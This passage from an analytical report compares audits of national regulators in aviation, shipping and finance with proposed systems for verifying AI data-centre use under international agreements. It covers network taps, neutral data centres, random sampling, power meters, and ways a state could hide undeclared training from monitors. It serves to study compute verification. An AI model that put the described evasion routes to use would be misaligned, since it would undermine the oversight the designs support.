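If 700 questions apply to state B and it satisfies 490, it scores 70 per cent. Every question counts equally, so B loses as much for a missing legal procedure as for failing to follow up a dangerous fault. ICAO therefore calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to safety. B can raise its score by correcting a problem and sending ICAO the evidence. ICAO checks new laws and procedures from its headquarters, but visits B again to confirm changes in practice.

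The most serious finding in an ICAO audit is a "significant safety concern", which means that the audited state lets an airline or other operator work below the minimum standards, creating an immediate risk. ICAO warns other states and publishes the concern if the audited state does not resolve it quickly. ICAO cannot ground operators itself, but other states may turn away the audited state's airlines. The Chicago Convention requires states to recognise each other's certificates, but not those that fall below ICAO's minimum standards.

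After an ICAO audit in January 2015 found serious weaknesses in Thailand's aviation regulator, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a safety concern that June and lifted it in October 2017, after Thailand had reorganised its regulator and rechecked its airlines.

### The maritime audits

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), another UN agency, audits how states carry out their duties under shipping treaties, including the supervision of ships on their registers. The audits were voluntary until January 2016, when IMO made them compulsory. Auditors report their findings, and the state responds with a plan to correct any problems. The first compulsory cycle covered 168 states, or 94 per cent of the membership, according to IIMS's *IMO concludes first mandatory audit cycle covering 168 Member States*.

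IMO gives no overall score and keeps most of the results confidential. According to IMO's *Member State Audit Scheme*, each member state names one authorised person who can read the full reports on other states. Everyone else sees only anonymous summaries. IMO's *Analysis of consolidated audit summary reports (CASR)* identified five areas of recurring problems and four groups of causes from 68 audits between 2016 and 2019. Confidentiality probably makes states more willing to admit weaknesses, but it also prevents cargo owners and insurers from using the results to avoid badly supervised registers.

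IMO's auditors check ships only indirectly. Many states delegate ship inspections to classification societies, private organisations paid by shipowners. In those cases, IMO audits the state, the state supervises the society, and the society's surveyor inspects the ship.

### FATF's evaluations and lists

FATF's mutual evaluations cover money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness Compliance with FATF Standards* (2022) describes the two sets of ratings that visiting experts give each country. Forty ratings, one for each FATF recommendation, cover the country's laws and institutions. Another 11 cover results, such as whether supervisors make banks follow the rules. A country with a strict law against anonymous shell companies can still get a low rating for results if its police can't find out who owns them.

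A country with poor ratings may face a further review, with priority for larger financial systems. Any one of these results is enough:

- 20 or more of the 40 legal ratings are "partially compliant" or worse
- at least three of six core recommendations have such a rating, for example those on making money laundering a crime and on banks checking who their customers are
- six or more of the 11 ratings for results are "low"
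- nine or more are "low" or "moderate", and at least two of these are "low".

The review can put the country on one of two public lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to a plan for correcting serious weaknesses. Côte d'Ivoire joined it in October 2024. In June 2026 FATF's *grey list* (2026) recorded that the country had substantially completed its plan, including better supervision of banks and more prosecutions. FATF then sent a team to confirm that the reforms were real. On 30 October it removed Côte d'Ivoire, Bulgaria, Monaco and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, leaving 18 countries on the list.

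The "black list" consists of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to make their banks examine business with these countries more closely. For North Korea and Iran it also asks for countermeasures. According to FIN-FSA's *International cooperation* (2026), the countermeasures against North Korea include closing branches of North Korean banks and ending correspondent relationships, in which one bank makes payments on behalf of another.

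### Rules on paper and results

An audit of a regulator is useful to a verifier only if a good result means that the regulator controls the firms. FATF's own figures show that a regulator can get a good result while having far less control over firms than the result suggests. By December 2021, FATF and its regional partner bodies had published evaluations of 120 jurisdictions.

| Average share of good ratings | FATF members | Members of regional bodies only | All 120 |
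|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and institutions | 85% | 73% | 76% |
| Results | 43% | 14% | 21% |

Only 9 per cent of jurisdictions achieved good results on the ownership of companies and trusts, although 52 per cent had adequate laws. Only 10 per cent effectively supervised banks and other firms, the task that matters most to a verifier who relies on national regulators.

These figures exaggerate the gap somewhat, because FATF updated the legal ratings when countries improved their laws after an evaluation, but took the ratings for results from the original evaluations. For the recommendation on assessing risks, the share of good ratings rose from just over 50 per cent to 75 per cent after such updates. Even if all the legal ratings had started 25 percentage points lower, their average would have been about 51 per cent, still more than twice the figure for results.

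Countries also prepare for evaluations. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had completed their risk assessments in the year before the evaluators arrived, which left little time to act on them. FATF complains that many countries take a "tick box" approach. Evaluations still do some good, because a law passed to please evaluators can be enforced later. In its new round, FATF evaluates countries more often and puts more weight on results.

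The ratings for results are only the judgements of visiting experts, since nobody knows how much money criminals launder in a country. The ratings also can't show why a regulator performs badly. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes assessed in the world's least developed countries had low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Many of these governments lack money and trained staff. A verifier needs to know whether a state is unable or unwilling to enforce the rules, and a low rating could mean either.

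Aviation has a smaller gap of the same kind. ICAO divides its questions into eight elements, and compares their average scores over ten years for the 159 states it had dealt with under its current system:

| Element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Organisation of the regulator | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
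| Guidance and equipment for staff | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Continuing surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The first five elements, which mostly concern what a state needs before it can regulate, improved by an average of 9.6 percentage points. The last three, which concern what the regulator does with airlines, airports and pilots, improved by only 3.7. In West and Central Africa, states scored 83 per cent for their laws and 36 per cent for resolving safety problems. Worldwide, about 40 per cent of states have no working procedure for gradually increasing the penalties on airlines that fail to correct known faults.

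Unlike the IAEA, ICAO relies heavily on evidence that the audited state supplies. States must also tell ICAO where their rules differ from its standards, much as they declare nuclear material to the IAEA. Just over 60 per cent of the states ICAO has audited have an effective system for reporting these differences, and 80 per cent have difficulty publishing the important ones for pilots and airlines.

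Audit results can also go out of date. When ICAO audited states again, 50 scored higher, by an average of 21 points, and 39 scored lower, by an average of 15. ICAO sees the overall gain as a benefit of the audits, but scores changed enough in both directions that a verifier should be wary of old ones. Many scores are old, because ICAO has 193 member states and carried out only about 40 audits in three years.

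### Do good scores mean fewer accidents?

ICAO points out that there have been far fewer fatal accidents since 1999 than there would have been if traffic had grown as it did and the accident rate had stayed at even its lowest level of the previous 25 years. But ICAO acknowledges that aircraft and training also improved over this period. The comparison covers the whole world, so it cannot show whether states with better audit scores had fewer accidents. ICAO's *Internal Audit Report on the Aviation Safety Audit Process* found the audit procedures well designed and effectively implemented, but it did not compare the scores with accident records.

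Such a test is difficult because fatal accidents are rare. If a country's airlines make 100,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights, they can expect one accident in ten years, with a 37 per cent chance of none. In a country with twice the accident rate, the chance of none is still 14 per cent. Ten years without an accident is therefore weak evidence of a single regulator's quality. Researchers could combine data from many countries, but states with weak regulators also tend to have older aircraft and worse airports, which also cause accidents.

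The questions may also measure the wrong things. ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts* called in 2018 for revising them so that together they would reflect a state's ability to oversee safety. ICAO has revised them twice since.

Shipping should be easier to study, because port authorities detain many unsafe ships every year and publish the details. A researcher could test whether ships are detained less often if they are registered in states that did well in audits, but outsiders can't do this without public audit results for each state.

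### Boeing and the American regulator

A regulator can do well in an audit and still miss a dangerous fault, especially if it lets a firm check itself. ICAO allows states to delegate oversight work to other organisations, but it holds the states responsible for the result and expects them to keep enough staff to supervise the work. But most states have no effective system for supervising the examiners they appoint to test pilots, and about 45 per cent have none for supervising the doctors who certify that pilots are fit to fly.

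The best-known failure happened in the United States, where ICAO had rated the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), well above the world average. The FAA authorises Boeing employees to do much of the checking of new Boeing aircraft on its behalf. According to the US transport department's inspector general, the FAA initially delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. An FAA office of about 45 people supervised some 1,500 Boeing employees authorised to do such checks.

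During development Boeing gave more power to MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single sensor. Key FAA officials did not know about the change or did not understand its importance. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people.

A 2020 report by a committee of the US House of Representatives cited an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the authorised employees who responded had perceived potential undue pressure. These employees were supposed to act for the FAA when they checked an aircraft, but Boeing paid them and needed the aircraft approved. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own experts in Boeing's favour, so a larger FAA staff might not have been enough.

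Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the FAA's approval of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, China and the European Union grounded the aircraft before the United States did. The European regulator then examined the design itself and allowed the aircraft to fly again in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Foreign regulators could still check the aircraft directly when they no longer trusted the FAA as an intermediary.

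An ICAO audit could hardly have prevented this. Auditors can check whether a regulator has rules for supervising delegated work and enough people to apply them, but with one visit every several years they will not find a flaw in one aircraft's software.

### Direct checks at ports, airports and banks

States supplement these audits with their own inspections and bans. The Chicago Convention lets each state search foreign aircraft that land on its territory and inspect their documents. European countries use this right for "ramp inspections", in which inspectors board a foreign aircraft between flights and check its condition, equipment and crew licences. The European Union also bans airlines it considers unsafe, and sometimes every airline from a country whose regulator it does not trust. In July 2007 it banned all Indonesian airlines, and lifted the last of these bans in 2018.

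The United States also assesses other countries' aviation safety. FAA officials visit the foreign regulator and apply ICAO's standards, so their check is as indirect as ICAO's own, but it gives the United States a second assessment under its own control. If a regulator fails, its country's airlines cannot add flights to the United States. This restriction applied to Mexican airlines from May 2021 to September 2023.

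Ships face the most thorough direct checks. Port inspectors can board a foreign ship, examine its hull, engines and lifeboats, and detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. Port authorities in Europe and Canada coordinate their inspections under the Paris Memorandum. They carry out roughly 17,000 inspections a year and detain about 4 per cent of the ships they inspect. A register whose ships are often detained goes on a public blacklist, and ports then inspect its ships more frequently.

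The ports also use IMO's audits. Under rules they introduced in 2011, a ship can count as low-risk only if the state that registered it has undergone an IMO audit. Ports inspect low-risk ships every two to three years and high-risk ships every five or six months. An honest state therefore benefits from an audit even though the findings stay confidential, because its ships can qualify for less frequent inspections.

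Port inspections seem to improve ships. Cariou, Mejia and Wolff (2008) studied 4,080 observations from Swedish inspections between 1996 and 2001, and found that inspectors reported 63 per cent fewer defects at a ship's next inspection. Some of the drop may be chance, because a ship with unusually many defects at one inspection will probably have fewer at the next. But shipowners had a strong reason to make repairs, since a detained ship earns nothing.

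In finance, the direct check is weaker. A bank that handles payments for a foreign bank sees some of the transactions and can ask about suspicious ones. American rules require banks to consider the quality of supervision in the foreign bank's country, as The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains. Banks do not have to treat every customer from a grey-listed country as high-risk. They often take FATF's lists into account in these judgements, so their caution is not fully independent evidence. A bank may also drop a whole country's customers because checking them costs more than they bring in.

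All these checks take place in the verifier's own country. Ships enter its ports, aircraft land at its airports, and payments pass through its banks, so the verifier does not have to send anyone abroad. A ferry that never leaves its home coast escapes foreign port inspection, and a missile in storage would escape this kind of check for the same reason.

### Why states accept these audits

The audits put few military secrets at risk. The Chicago Convention does not apply to military, customs or police aircraft, and the main treaty on ship safety exempts warships. An ICAO auditor who reads the training records of civil aviation inspectors learns little that would help an enemy. In the bargaining model, this openness barely changes what either side can expect from a conflict.

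States also have less reason to cheat. A government that neglects air safety endangers its own passengers, and every airline benefits when people trust flying. If cheating brings little gain, a modest chance of detection is enough to deter it. The incentive to cheat is stronger in shipping and finance, where a state can earn fees by offering shipowners a cheap, undemanding register or by asking investors few questions. The wide gap FATF finds between laws and results, and the need for frequent port inspections, are consistent with some states profiting from weak enforcement.

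Exclusion is expensive for most states. Kida and Paetzold (2021), writing for the International Monetary Fund, estimated from data on 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017 that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP after grey-listing. The figure is uncertain because countries that FATF lists often have other problems that deter investors. Grey-listing can also slow payments and raise the cost of compliance, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). By 2022 FATF had publicly identified more than 80 jurisdictions, and over 60 of them had made the reforms needed to leave the process.

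The threat works less well against a state that has already lost access or is willing to do without it. Iran has not carried out most of its FATF action plan since 2016, despite the countermeasures. Large economies are also harder to punish. FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 because of its invasion of Ukraine, but has not put Russia on either list.

Audits of regulators are least useful when the government itself wants to break the rules. In 2022, after Western sanctions cut Russian airlines off from foreign leasing companies, Russia put hundreds of the companies' aircraft on its own register and kept flying them, although many were still registered abroad. The government had changed the law to allow this, so it was not a failure by the Russian regulator. ICAO declared a significant safety concern. By then the European Union and the United States had closed their airspace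 to Russian airlines, so they had little access left to withdraw.

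## Verifying how AI data centres are used

Audits of national regulators would be a weak check on an agreement about AI, because governments can train powerful AI themselves or have companies do it for them. Several researchers have therefore designed systems that would let a verifier check directly what a data centre computes. Nobody has built a complete system, so the evidence consists of designs, a few prototypes and some laboratory measurements.

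### What each side wants to know and to hide

Suppose states A and B agree to declare any large AI training run in advance and to follow certain rules during it. In training, an AI model learns from data. Training the most capable models occupies thousands of specialised chips for months. The same chips can also be used for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests.

A would want to know how much computing B's data centres did, whether they were training models or running them, and whether the work followed the rules. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) explains that a treaty can set its threshold as a total number of calculations or as a number per second. Other rules would concern the models themselves. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the examples of testing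 a model for dangerous abilities before wide release and restricting the use of weapons data in training. They argue that much of the work is the same whatever the rule. The verifier must establish which models, data and code the prover used, and can then run tests on them.

These are also the things B most wants to hide. A model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. B's companies will want to protect their code, training methods and customers' data. Its armed forces may want to conceal what they use AI for and where. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) points out that inspectors could also learn how quickly B can mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

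According to Harack and colleagues, a state's electricity use can help reveal an undeclared data centre but provides very little information about the calculations inside. Measuring from a distance is therefore not enough, and A needs some access to B's records, which contain B's secrets.

### The Oxford design

In their Oxford study, Harack and colleagues deliberately assume difficult conditions, in which developers can spread training over many small data centres, better algorithms keep reducing the computing a given model needs, and a treaty may have to cover secret military uses. Ideally, B could do its computing in complete privacy and still prove later exactly what it had done. No existing system achieves this, but the researchers think states could come close by combining four elements.

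One approach uses hardware that both sides have checked. The verifier's inspectors go through the prover's data centre and confirm that the chips and cables match an agreed plan. They do most of this work at the start, then return at random times, when they suspect a violation, or when the prover changes its equipment. Between visits, cameras and other sensors watch for tampering. The sensors can detect someone opening a cabinet without detecting what the chips calculate, so they reveal little about the prover's work. Repairs are harder to handle, because AI chips often fail and an inspector may have to watch each replacement.

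The second is a guarded digital boundary, which no data should cross unnoticed. B could cut the data centre off from outside networks and have couriers deliver encrypted files. Alternatively, equipment at the boundary could log all traffic, or use two keys, one from A and one from B, to encrypt everything that leaves, so that neither can read it alone. A could also withhold its key until a newly trained model passes the agreed tests. Until then, B could not use a model it had paid for, so it would have a strong reason to settle any doubts.

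The third element is cryptographic commitments, the digital fingerprints that researchers have also proposed for lists of warheads. As B's computers work, they produce a fingerprint of each record of data, code or model weights and send it to A, so B cannot replace the record later without A noticing. B could produce the fingerprints with "confidential computing", a security feature of some AI chips that lets a chip provide evidence of which program it is running. It could also use new network equipment that fingerprints the traffic between groups of chips. Fingerprinting the traffic between every pair of chips would be impractical because there is too much of it.

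Finally, B sends the encrypted records to a neutral data centre, probably in a third country. Both sides have inspected the data centre and continue to monitor it. Computers there confirm that the records match the fingerprints and run A's tests on the records. Both sides learn the results, and the computers delete the records. If the agreement banned training on certain biological data, for example, a test could search B's training data for it and report only whether it found any.

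This is direct verification with an information barrier. A helps inspect the hardware and chooses the tests, without going through a national regulator. The host country is not an intermediary either, since it does not judge whether B complies. The neutral data centre serves much the same purpose as the sealed machine that measures a warhead and turns on a green or red light, but the data centre can run new tests when the rules change.

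A pass-or-fail result contains too little information to be a practical way of stealing a model. Even at 300 results a day, transmitting one gigabyte would take about 73,000 years, and a large model's weights are far larger. But a single result can reveal something sensitive if A chooses the question, such as whether a model has learned from submarine data. B will therefore want to read A's tests beforehand, while A will want to keep some of them secret so that B cannot prepare a model to pass them. Harack and colleagues suggest that B could run its own checks on the hidden parts of A's tests, without seeing them, to find out whether they do anything beyond their stated purpose.

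Some questions may need human judgement. An assessor could examine records inside the neutral data centre and send out only a yes or a no. The assessor would still remember the records, so the two states might ban them from working for any government or leading AI company for some years. In an extreme case, the assessor might have to live in isolation, which the Oxford team considers unworkable in most situations.

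B may also want to keep the location of its military computing secret. The Oxford study suggests building a small data centre inside a standard shipping container. Both sides would check the container, and B could then move it anywhere. Its verification signals would travel through B's own network, which would disguise where they came from.

The design can check only rules that a computer can test on digital records. On its own, it also cannot verify the work of AI systems that use outside tools such as the internet, because information then enters and leaves in ways that are hard to check. This excludes a lot of ordinary use, since many current AI systems routinely search the web and operate other software.

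The neutral data centre is also the least certain part. Harack and colleagues believe construction could start at once, but they know of no public solution to the security problems. No civilian AI data centre is thought to be able to withstand a serious attack by a state with strong cyber forces, and the neutral one would hold both sides' secrets. They call the feasibility of such a data centre a major crux for AI verification.

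### Keeping the records at home

Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which B's records never leave its own data centre, even in encrypted form. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and it invites experts to point out mistakes.

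The system relies on network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. A stock exchange in Frankfurt already uses 60 such devices to record its traffic. In B's data centre the process would be as follows:

1. Taps on the outside connections of each group of chips fingerprint all the traffic.
2. The fingerprints go to both A and B. B recalculates them to make sure that the taps are sending nothing else.
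3. B keeps the full records, with a list of what each one is supposed to be.
4. Later, A picks some fingerprints at random, and B has to feed the matching records into an isolated set of computers in the same building.
5. Three computers, one trusted by A, one by B and one by a third party, compare the records with the fingerprints and repeat the calculations.
6. The computers test whether the work followed the rules. A result leaves the building only if all three agree.

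The computers repeat the calculations because a fingerprint shows only that B has not changed a record, not that the record was true in the first place. B might claim that an approved model wrote an answer when a secret one did. If the computers run the approved model on the same request and get the same answer, B's claim is probably true.

The answers may differ slightly even if B is honest. Chips round their results, and the rounding errors depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. Repeating a calculation exactly therefore requires knowing details such as the type of chip, the software, and how many requests the chip handled at once. Cankaya has exactly reproduced the calculations of a model with 4 billion parameters (another word for weights) in this way, but the software is not yet built for speed, and the largest models are many times bigger.

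### What random checks can find

A does not need to check everything. If a share p of the records breaks the rules and A checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

With p at 1 per cent and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. Smaller violations need more checks:

| Share of records that break the rules | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
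|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63% | 95% | more than 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 0.1 per cent | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |

The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that involve violations and hardly at all on the total number of records, so sampling takes little extra work as data centres grow. It works best against large violations. If B used 5 per cent of its recorded computing for a forbidden training run, and each record covered the same amount of computing, 60 checks would have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the run. But 300 checks would have only a 0.03 per cent chance of finding a single forbidden request among a million.

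The formula also assumes that a check detects any violation it examines. That is reasonable for checking whether B used an approved model, but less so when a computer has to decide whether an answer helped someone plan a cyber attack. If each check had only a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation it examined, the probability that 300 checks would find at least one would fall from 95 to 78 per cent.

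Sampling also covers only recorded work. It cannot detect a calculation whose results never passed a tap, or one that ran in a data centre that A does not know about. The IAEA's random measurements of containers in a declared store have the same limitation.

Cankaya argues that imperfect checks are enough because a cheating state has to stay hidden every time. A state will be deterred from cheating if the chance of discovery, multiplied by the harm it would suffer if discovered, is greater than what it could gain. Coe and Vaynman's model has a similar condition. This condition is harder to meet in AI if a government believes that one secret training run could give it a lasting lead.

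A zero-knowledge proof could eventually replace the isolated computers. B's machines would prove that a model had produced a certain output, and no device from A would handle the records. But the proofs are slow. In one experiment, a single chip took 803 seconds to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, which allows about 108 proofs a day.

Cankaya works this out for 200,000 chips that answer 17 billion requests a day. If B set aside 100 chips to produce about 11,000 proofs a day and all the proofs were correct, A could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.028 per cent of the requests broke the rules. That limit would still allow almost 5 million rule-breaking requests a day. A model 100 times larger would need about ten times as many chips for the same number of proofs, if the trend measured on smaller models continues.

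### Six layers of verification

The RAND paper covers more methods in less engineering detail. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four questions:

- Did B do the computing it declared?
- Did that computing follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do anything else?
- Does B have data centres that it has not declared?

A state that wants to cheat will look for whichever of the four questions the verifier is worst at answering, so answering three well helps little if the verifier neglects the fourth. Baker and colleagues describe six "layers", each of which could in principle address all four.

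| Layer | How it works | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The chips log their own activity for confidential analysis | Shows most about how B uses the chips | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Jointly checked devices compare the traffic between chips with B's declarations | Can be added to existing chips | The strongest versions need new hardware next to the chips |
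| Physical sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate total computing, and separate computers repeat some of the declared work | Can be added to existing chips | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations | Simple and nearly ready | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Staff may lie successfully |
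| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted signals and hacking | May need no cooperation | Other states cannot easily check the findings |

The last three depend on people rather than equipment, and states could introduce them soonest. They have a reasonable record. In Iraq, Hussein Kamil's defection exposed biological weapons that UNSCOM had not found. All three are less useful against a small secret project, which needs only a few trusted staff.

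Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", and the benefit of combining them depends on whether that is true. If two layers each miss a violation one time in five and their failures are unrelated, both will miss it one time in 25. But a government that controls the building could interfere with both taps and sensors, and the same police force could intimidate whistleblowers and coach staff for interviews. Adding layers therefore probably helps less than this calculation suggests. The paper is based on published research and 18 interviews with experts, and does not test any of the layers.

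The three proposals ask the two sides to trust different things:

| | Oxford | RAND | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the sides must trust | Hardware that they have inspected together, including the neutral data centre | Chips, added devices or people, depending on the layer | Simple optical parts, physical security, and each side's own computer |
| Where the tests take place | A neutral data centre | Protected chips or small, jointly secured groups of computers | An isolated room in the prover's data centre |
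| What is ready | Confidential computing on some chips | Measures that rely on people | Commercial network taps and optical parts, but no complete system |
| Time needed | A few years of serious effort | Little preparation for measures that rely on people, substantial research for the rest | A target of weeks or months to deploy |

Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. These figures for cost and time are engineering goals and do not show that anyone can meet them. The Oxford team thinks equipment outside the chips could be ready after as little as several months of concentrated work, whereas new features inside chips would take several years to reach a useful share of the world's computers.

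### Measurements and prototypes

In 2026 researchers published measurements, analyses and designs for parts of these systems. Power meters are attractive because they are simple and reveal little about a model. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) examined how much undeclared computing these meters could rule out. It assumed that nobody can falsify the readings and that the declared work took place, and both assumptions favour the verifier.

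Even so, a meter shows only the total power a machine draws. The verifier cannot see how much of it goes into calculations, or how those divide between declared and secret work. The amount of computing done per unit of electricity can vary with the numbers a chip processes and the settings it runs at, and the prover controls both. If a prover could use this to hide extra work equal to 5 per cent of the capacity of a data centre with 100,000 chips, the work of 5,000 chips would go unnoticed. By the RAND paper's definition, thousands of chips running for several months count as large-scale AI.

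More detailed readings may work better. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current flowing into a newer NVIDIA chip, the H200, during training, inference and other work. Some of the recordings include training hidden within declared inference, the cheating a verifier would most need to recognise. But Harack and colleagues warn that power measurements taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip even when it uses confidential computing, and they would treat such readings as secret too.

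*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a network tap that would sit where a data centre connects to the outside world. Processors from both parties would calculate the same fingerprints of the traffic and check each other. The design allows for connections of 100 gigabits per second, which are typical there. The tap would make it harder to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but would not prevent the work itself. It also cannot rule out hidden messages in what users type, because people can type anything.

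*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares how ready various methods are with how useful they would be to a treaty. It finds that most of the methods best suited to a treaty still need research or are speculative, and that those already available would contribute little. The pilot by OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic fits this pattern because it used existing confidential computing, current versions of which Baker and colleagues expect to be open to hacking.

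States that want an agreement before better methods exist could choose rules that are easier to check. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require chips to be switched off if the available methods could not show that their use complied with the rules, and inspectors could confirm that they stayed off. The draft also allows limits on the speed of the connections between chips, so that the chips could still run models but not train large ones. Verifiers need less access to secrets under such rules, but the prover gives up much more computing.

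### Hardware that neither side fully trusts

One objection to any system that relies on chips is that nobody can be sure what a chip does. Researchers have altered chips during manufacture in ways that are almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. NVIDIA did not design confidential computing on its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks. Physicists faced the same problem of authentication and equipment certification with warheads, but the machines here are far more complicated.

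Harack and colleagues would rely as much as possible on simple devices outside the AI chips. These do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two sides could make them together in a factory with older technology. Cankaya doubts that rivals will ever trust the same processor, and argues that in three decades nuclear researchers have achieved such trust only with extremely simple electronics. In the MIRI design, A and B therefore each rely on their own computer and compare the results. The only parts that both have to trust contain no processor. A basic optical splitter, for example, is made of fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

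The two approaches overlap, because the Oxford study also mentions, as a question for further research, using several untrusted devices that check one another. Comparing results is probably the better starting point, since it avoids having to prove that a complicated chip contains nothing hidden. It still needs guards and sensors to make sure nobody bypasses the equipment, and the guards could themselves be spies.

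Another difficulty is that the computers being compared will sometimes disagree by accident. If one honest check in 1,000 fails because of a technical fault, an audit of 300 records has a 26 per cent chance of producing at least one false alarm. A government can badly misread ambiguous evidence, as the case of Iraq shows. The agreement will soon collapse if A treats every failure as cheating, but if A excuses them all, B can cheat and blame the equipment.

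A could also cause faults on purpose, because its computer can pass on a little information by refusing to agree. Cankaya suggests that the two sides investigate once faults exceed a set limit. Baker and colleagues propose responding to unclear evidence in steps, starting with a request for clarification and moving on to focused investigations, closer monitoring, a temporary shutdown and partial penalties. Such a procedure would help, but someone still has to decide when to move to the next step.

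### Chips that nobody declares

Harack and colleagues propose looking for undeclared data centres with satellites, intelligence and electricity records, and by tracking specialised chips. They also suggest that A and B could compare B's declared electricity grid with A's estimates inside a protected computer. The comparison might reveal a large unexplained consumer of power without either side handing over its full data. But A could choose its estimates to learn more about the grid than B intended, and B could find out how good A's intelligence was.

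These methods should work reasonably well against a very large data centre, which needs a lot of power and many scarce chips, but less well against many small ones. Both the RAND paper and *How to Catch a GPU* leave ordinary consumer hardware out of their main analysis, although the Oxford study notes that the most powerful consumer graphics chips are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. A treaty would have to count these chips, limit what they can do, or accept the gap in verification.

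The gap will probably grow. Chips improve and algorithms become more efficient, so a model that needs thousands of chips today may need far fewer later. Baker and colleagues concede that verification probably cannot keep a particular ability out of reach for ever. They see its purpose as overseeing the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that any limit on training would need constant adjustment and, eventually, tests of what models can do.

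### Whether better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley, a Canadian computer scientist writing for the defence website War on the Rocks, argues that solving one of these problems can make another worse. In Daley's example, the United States and China agree to declare large training runs in advance. If China fears that the monitoring data will reveal its secrets, it will restrict the data. The United States then becomes less certain that China is complying, and American opponents of the agreement can use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive checks, which increase China's fear. The same process can also begin on the Chinese side.

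AI may speed this up, because A can also use the software that detects a forbidden training run to draw other conclusions from the same data. A series of harmless-looking reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and, when combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and shipping records, when its next model is due. B also has to consider what A could learn in ten years by running better software on the data it has stored.

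The bargaining model supports part of this argument. In the earlier example, an agreement became possible when a barrier halved the leak of military secrets. If better software let A learn twice as much from the information that still got through, the leak would return to its original size and the agreement would fail. But the same software might also let A detect cheating with less access, which would reduce the leak. Better software can therefore make agreement easier or harder, depending on which effect is larger.

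Daley does not measure either effect, so the article identifies a risk without showing how serious it is. The historical evidence about the politics is stronger. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number through a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, not a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

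Daley's main remedy is "filterability": monitoring should separate the answer about compliance from all other information, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The Oxford and MIRI designs both try to do this. In the MIRI design, B receives a copy of every message sent to A, and B keeps the records. A can ask for old records to be put through new tests, so future software could reveal past cheating, but A's analysts never receive the records.

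Some information would still get through. The number of fingerprints might show how busy a data centre is. B's equipment can forward them in batches or at random times, which hides when the work took place but not necessarily how much was done. The barrier also can't limit what A learns from satellites and spies. Daley accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and regards filterability against a hostile state as unproven.

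The article also recommends joint technical tests before governments commit to positions. An international group of scientists ran such tests for the nuclear test ban, but took two decades, which would be far too slow for AI.

Speed also matters within an agreement, because discovering a forbidden training run gives A no warning if B has already finished and copied the model. Random checks of old records could come too late unless A makes them during training. The two-key version of the Oxford design offers more protection, because B could not use the finished model until A released its key. But A could also withhold its key for a model that B had trained legally, so B has good reason to prefer later checks of records.

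## National regulators and outside evaluators in an AI agreement

No complete system for checking AI data centres exists, so an agreement signed in the next year or two would depend mostly on people who already have some access to AI companies. Some work for governments, and others for organisations the companies invited in. In the autumn of 2026, several companies and evaluators published the terms of this access. These terms are better evidence of what an AI developer will accept than earlier statements of principle.

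### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager and colleagues propose the fullest plan for indirect verification of AI, an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave companies to national regulators. It would also offer direct monitoring on request, meant mainly for developing countries with few experts of their own.

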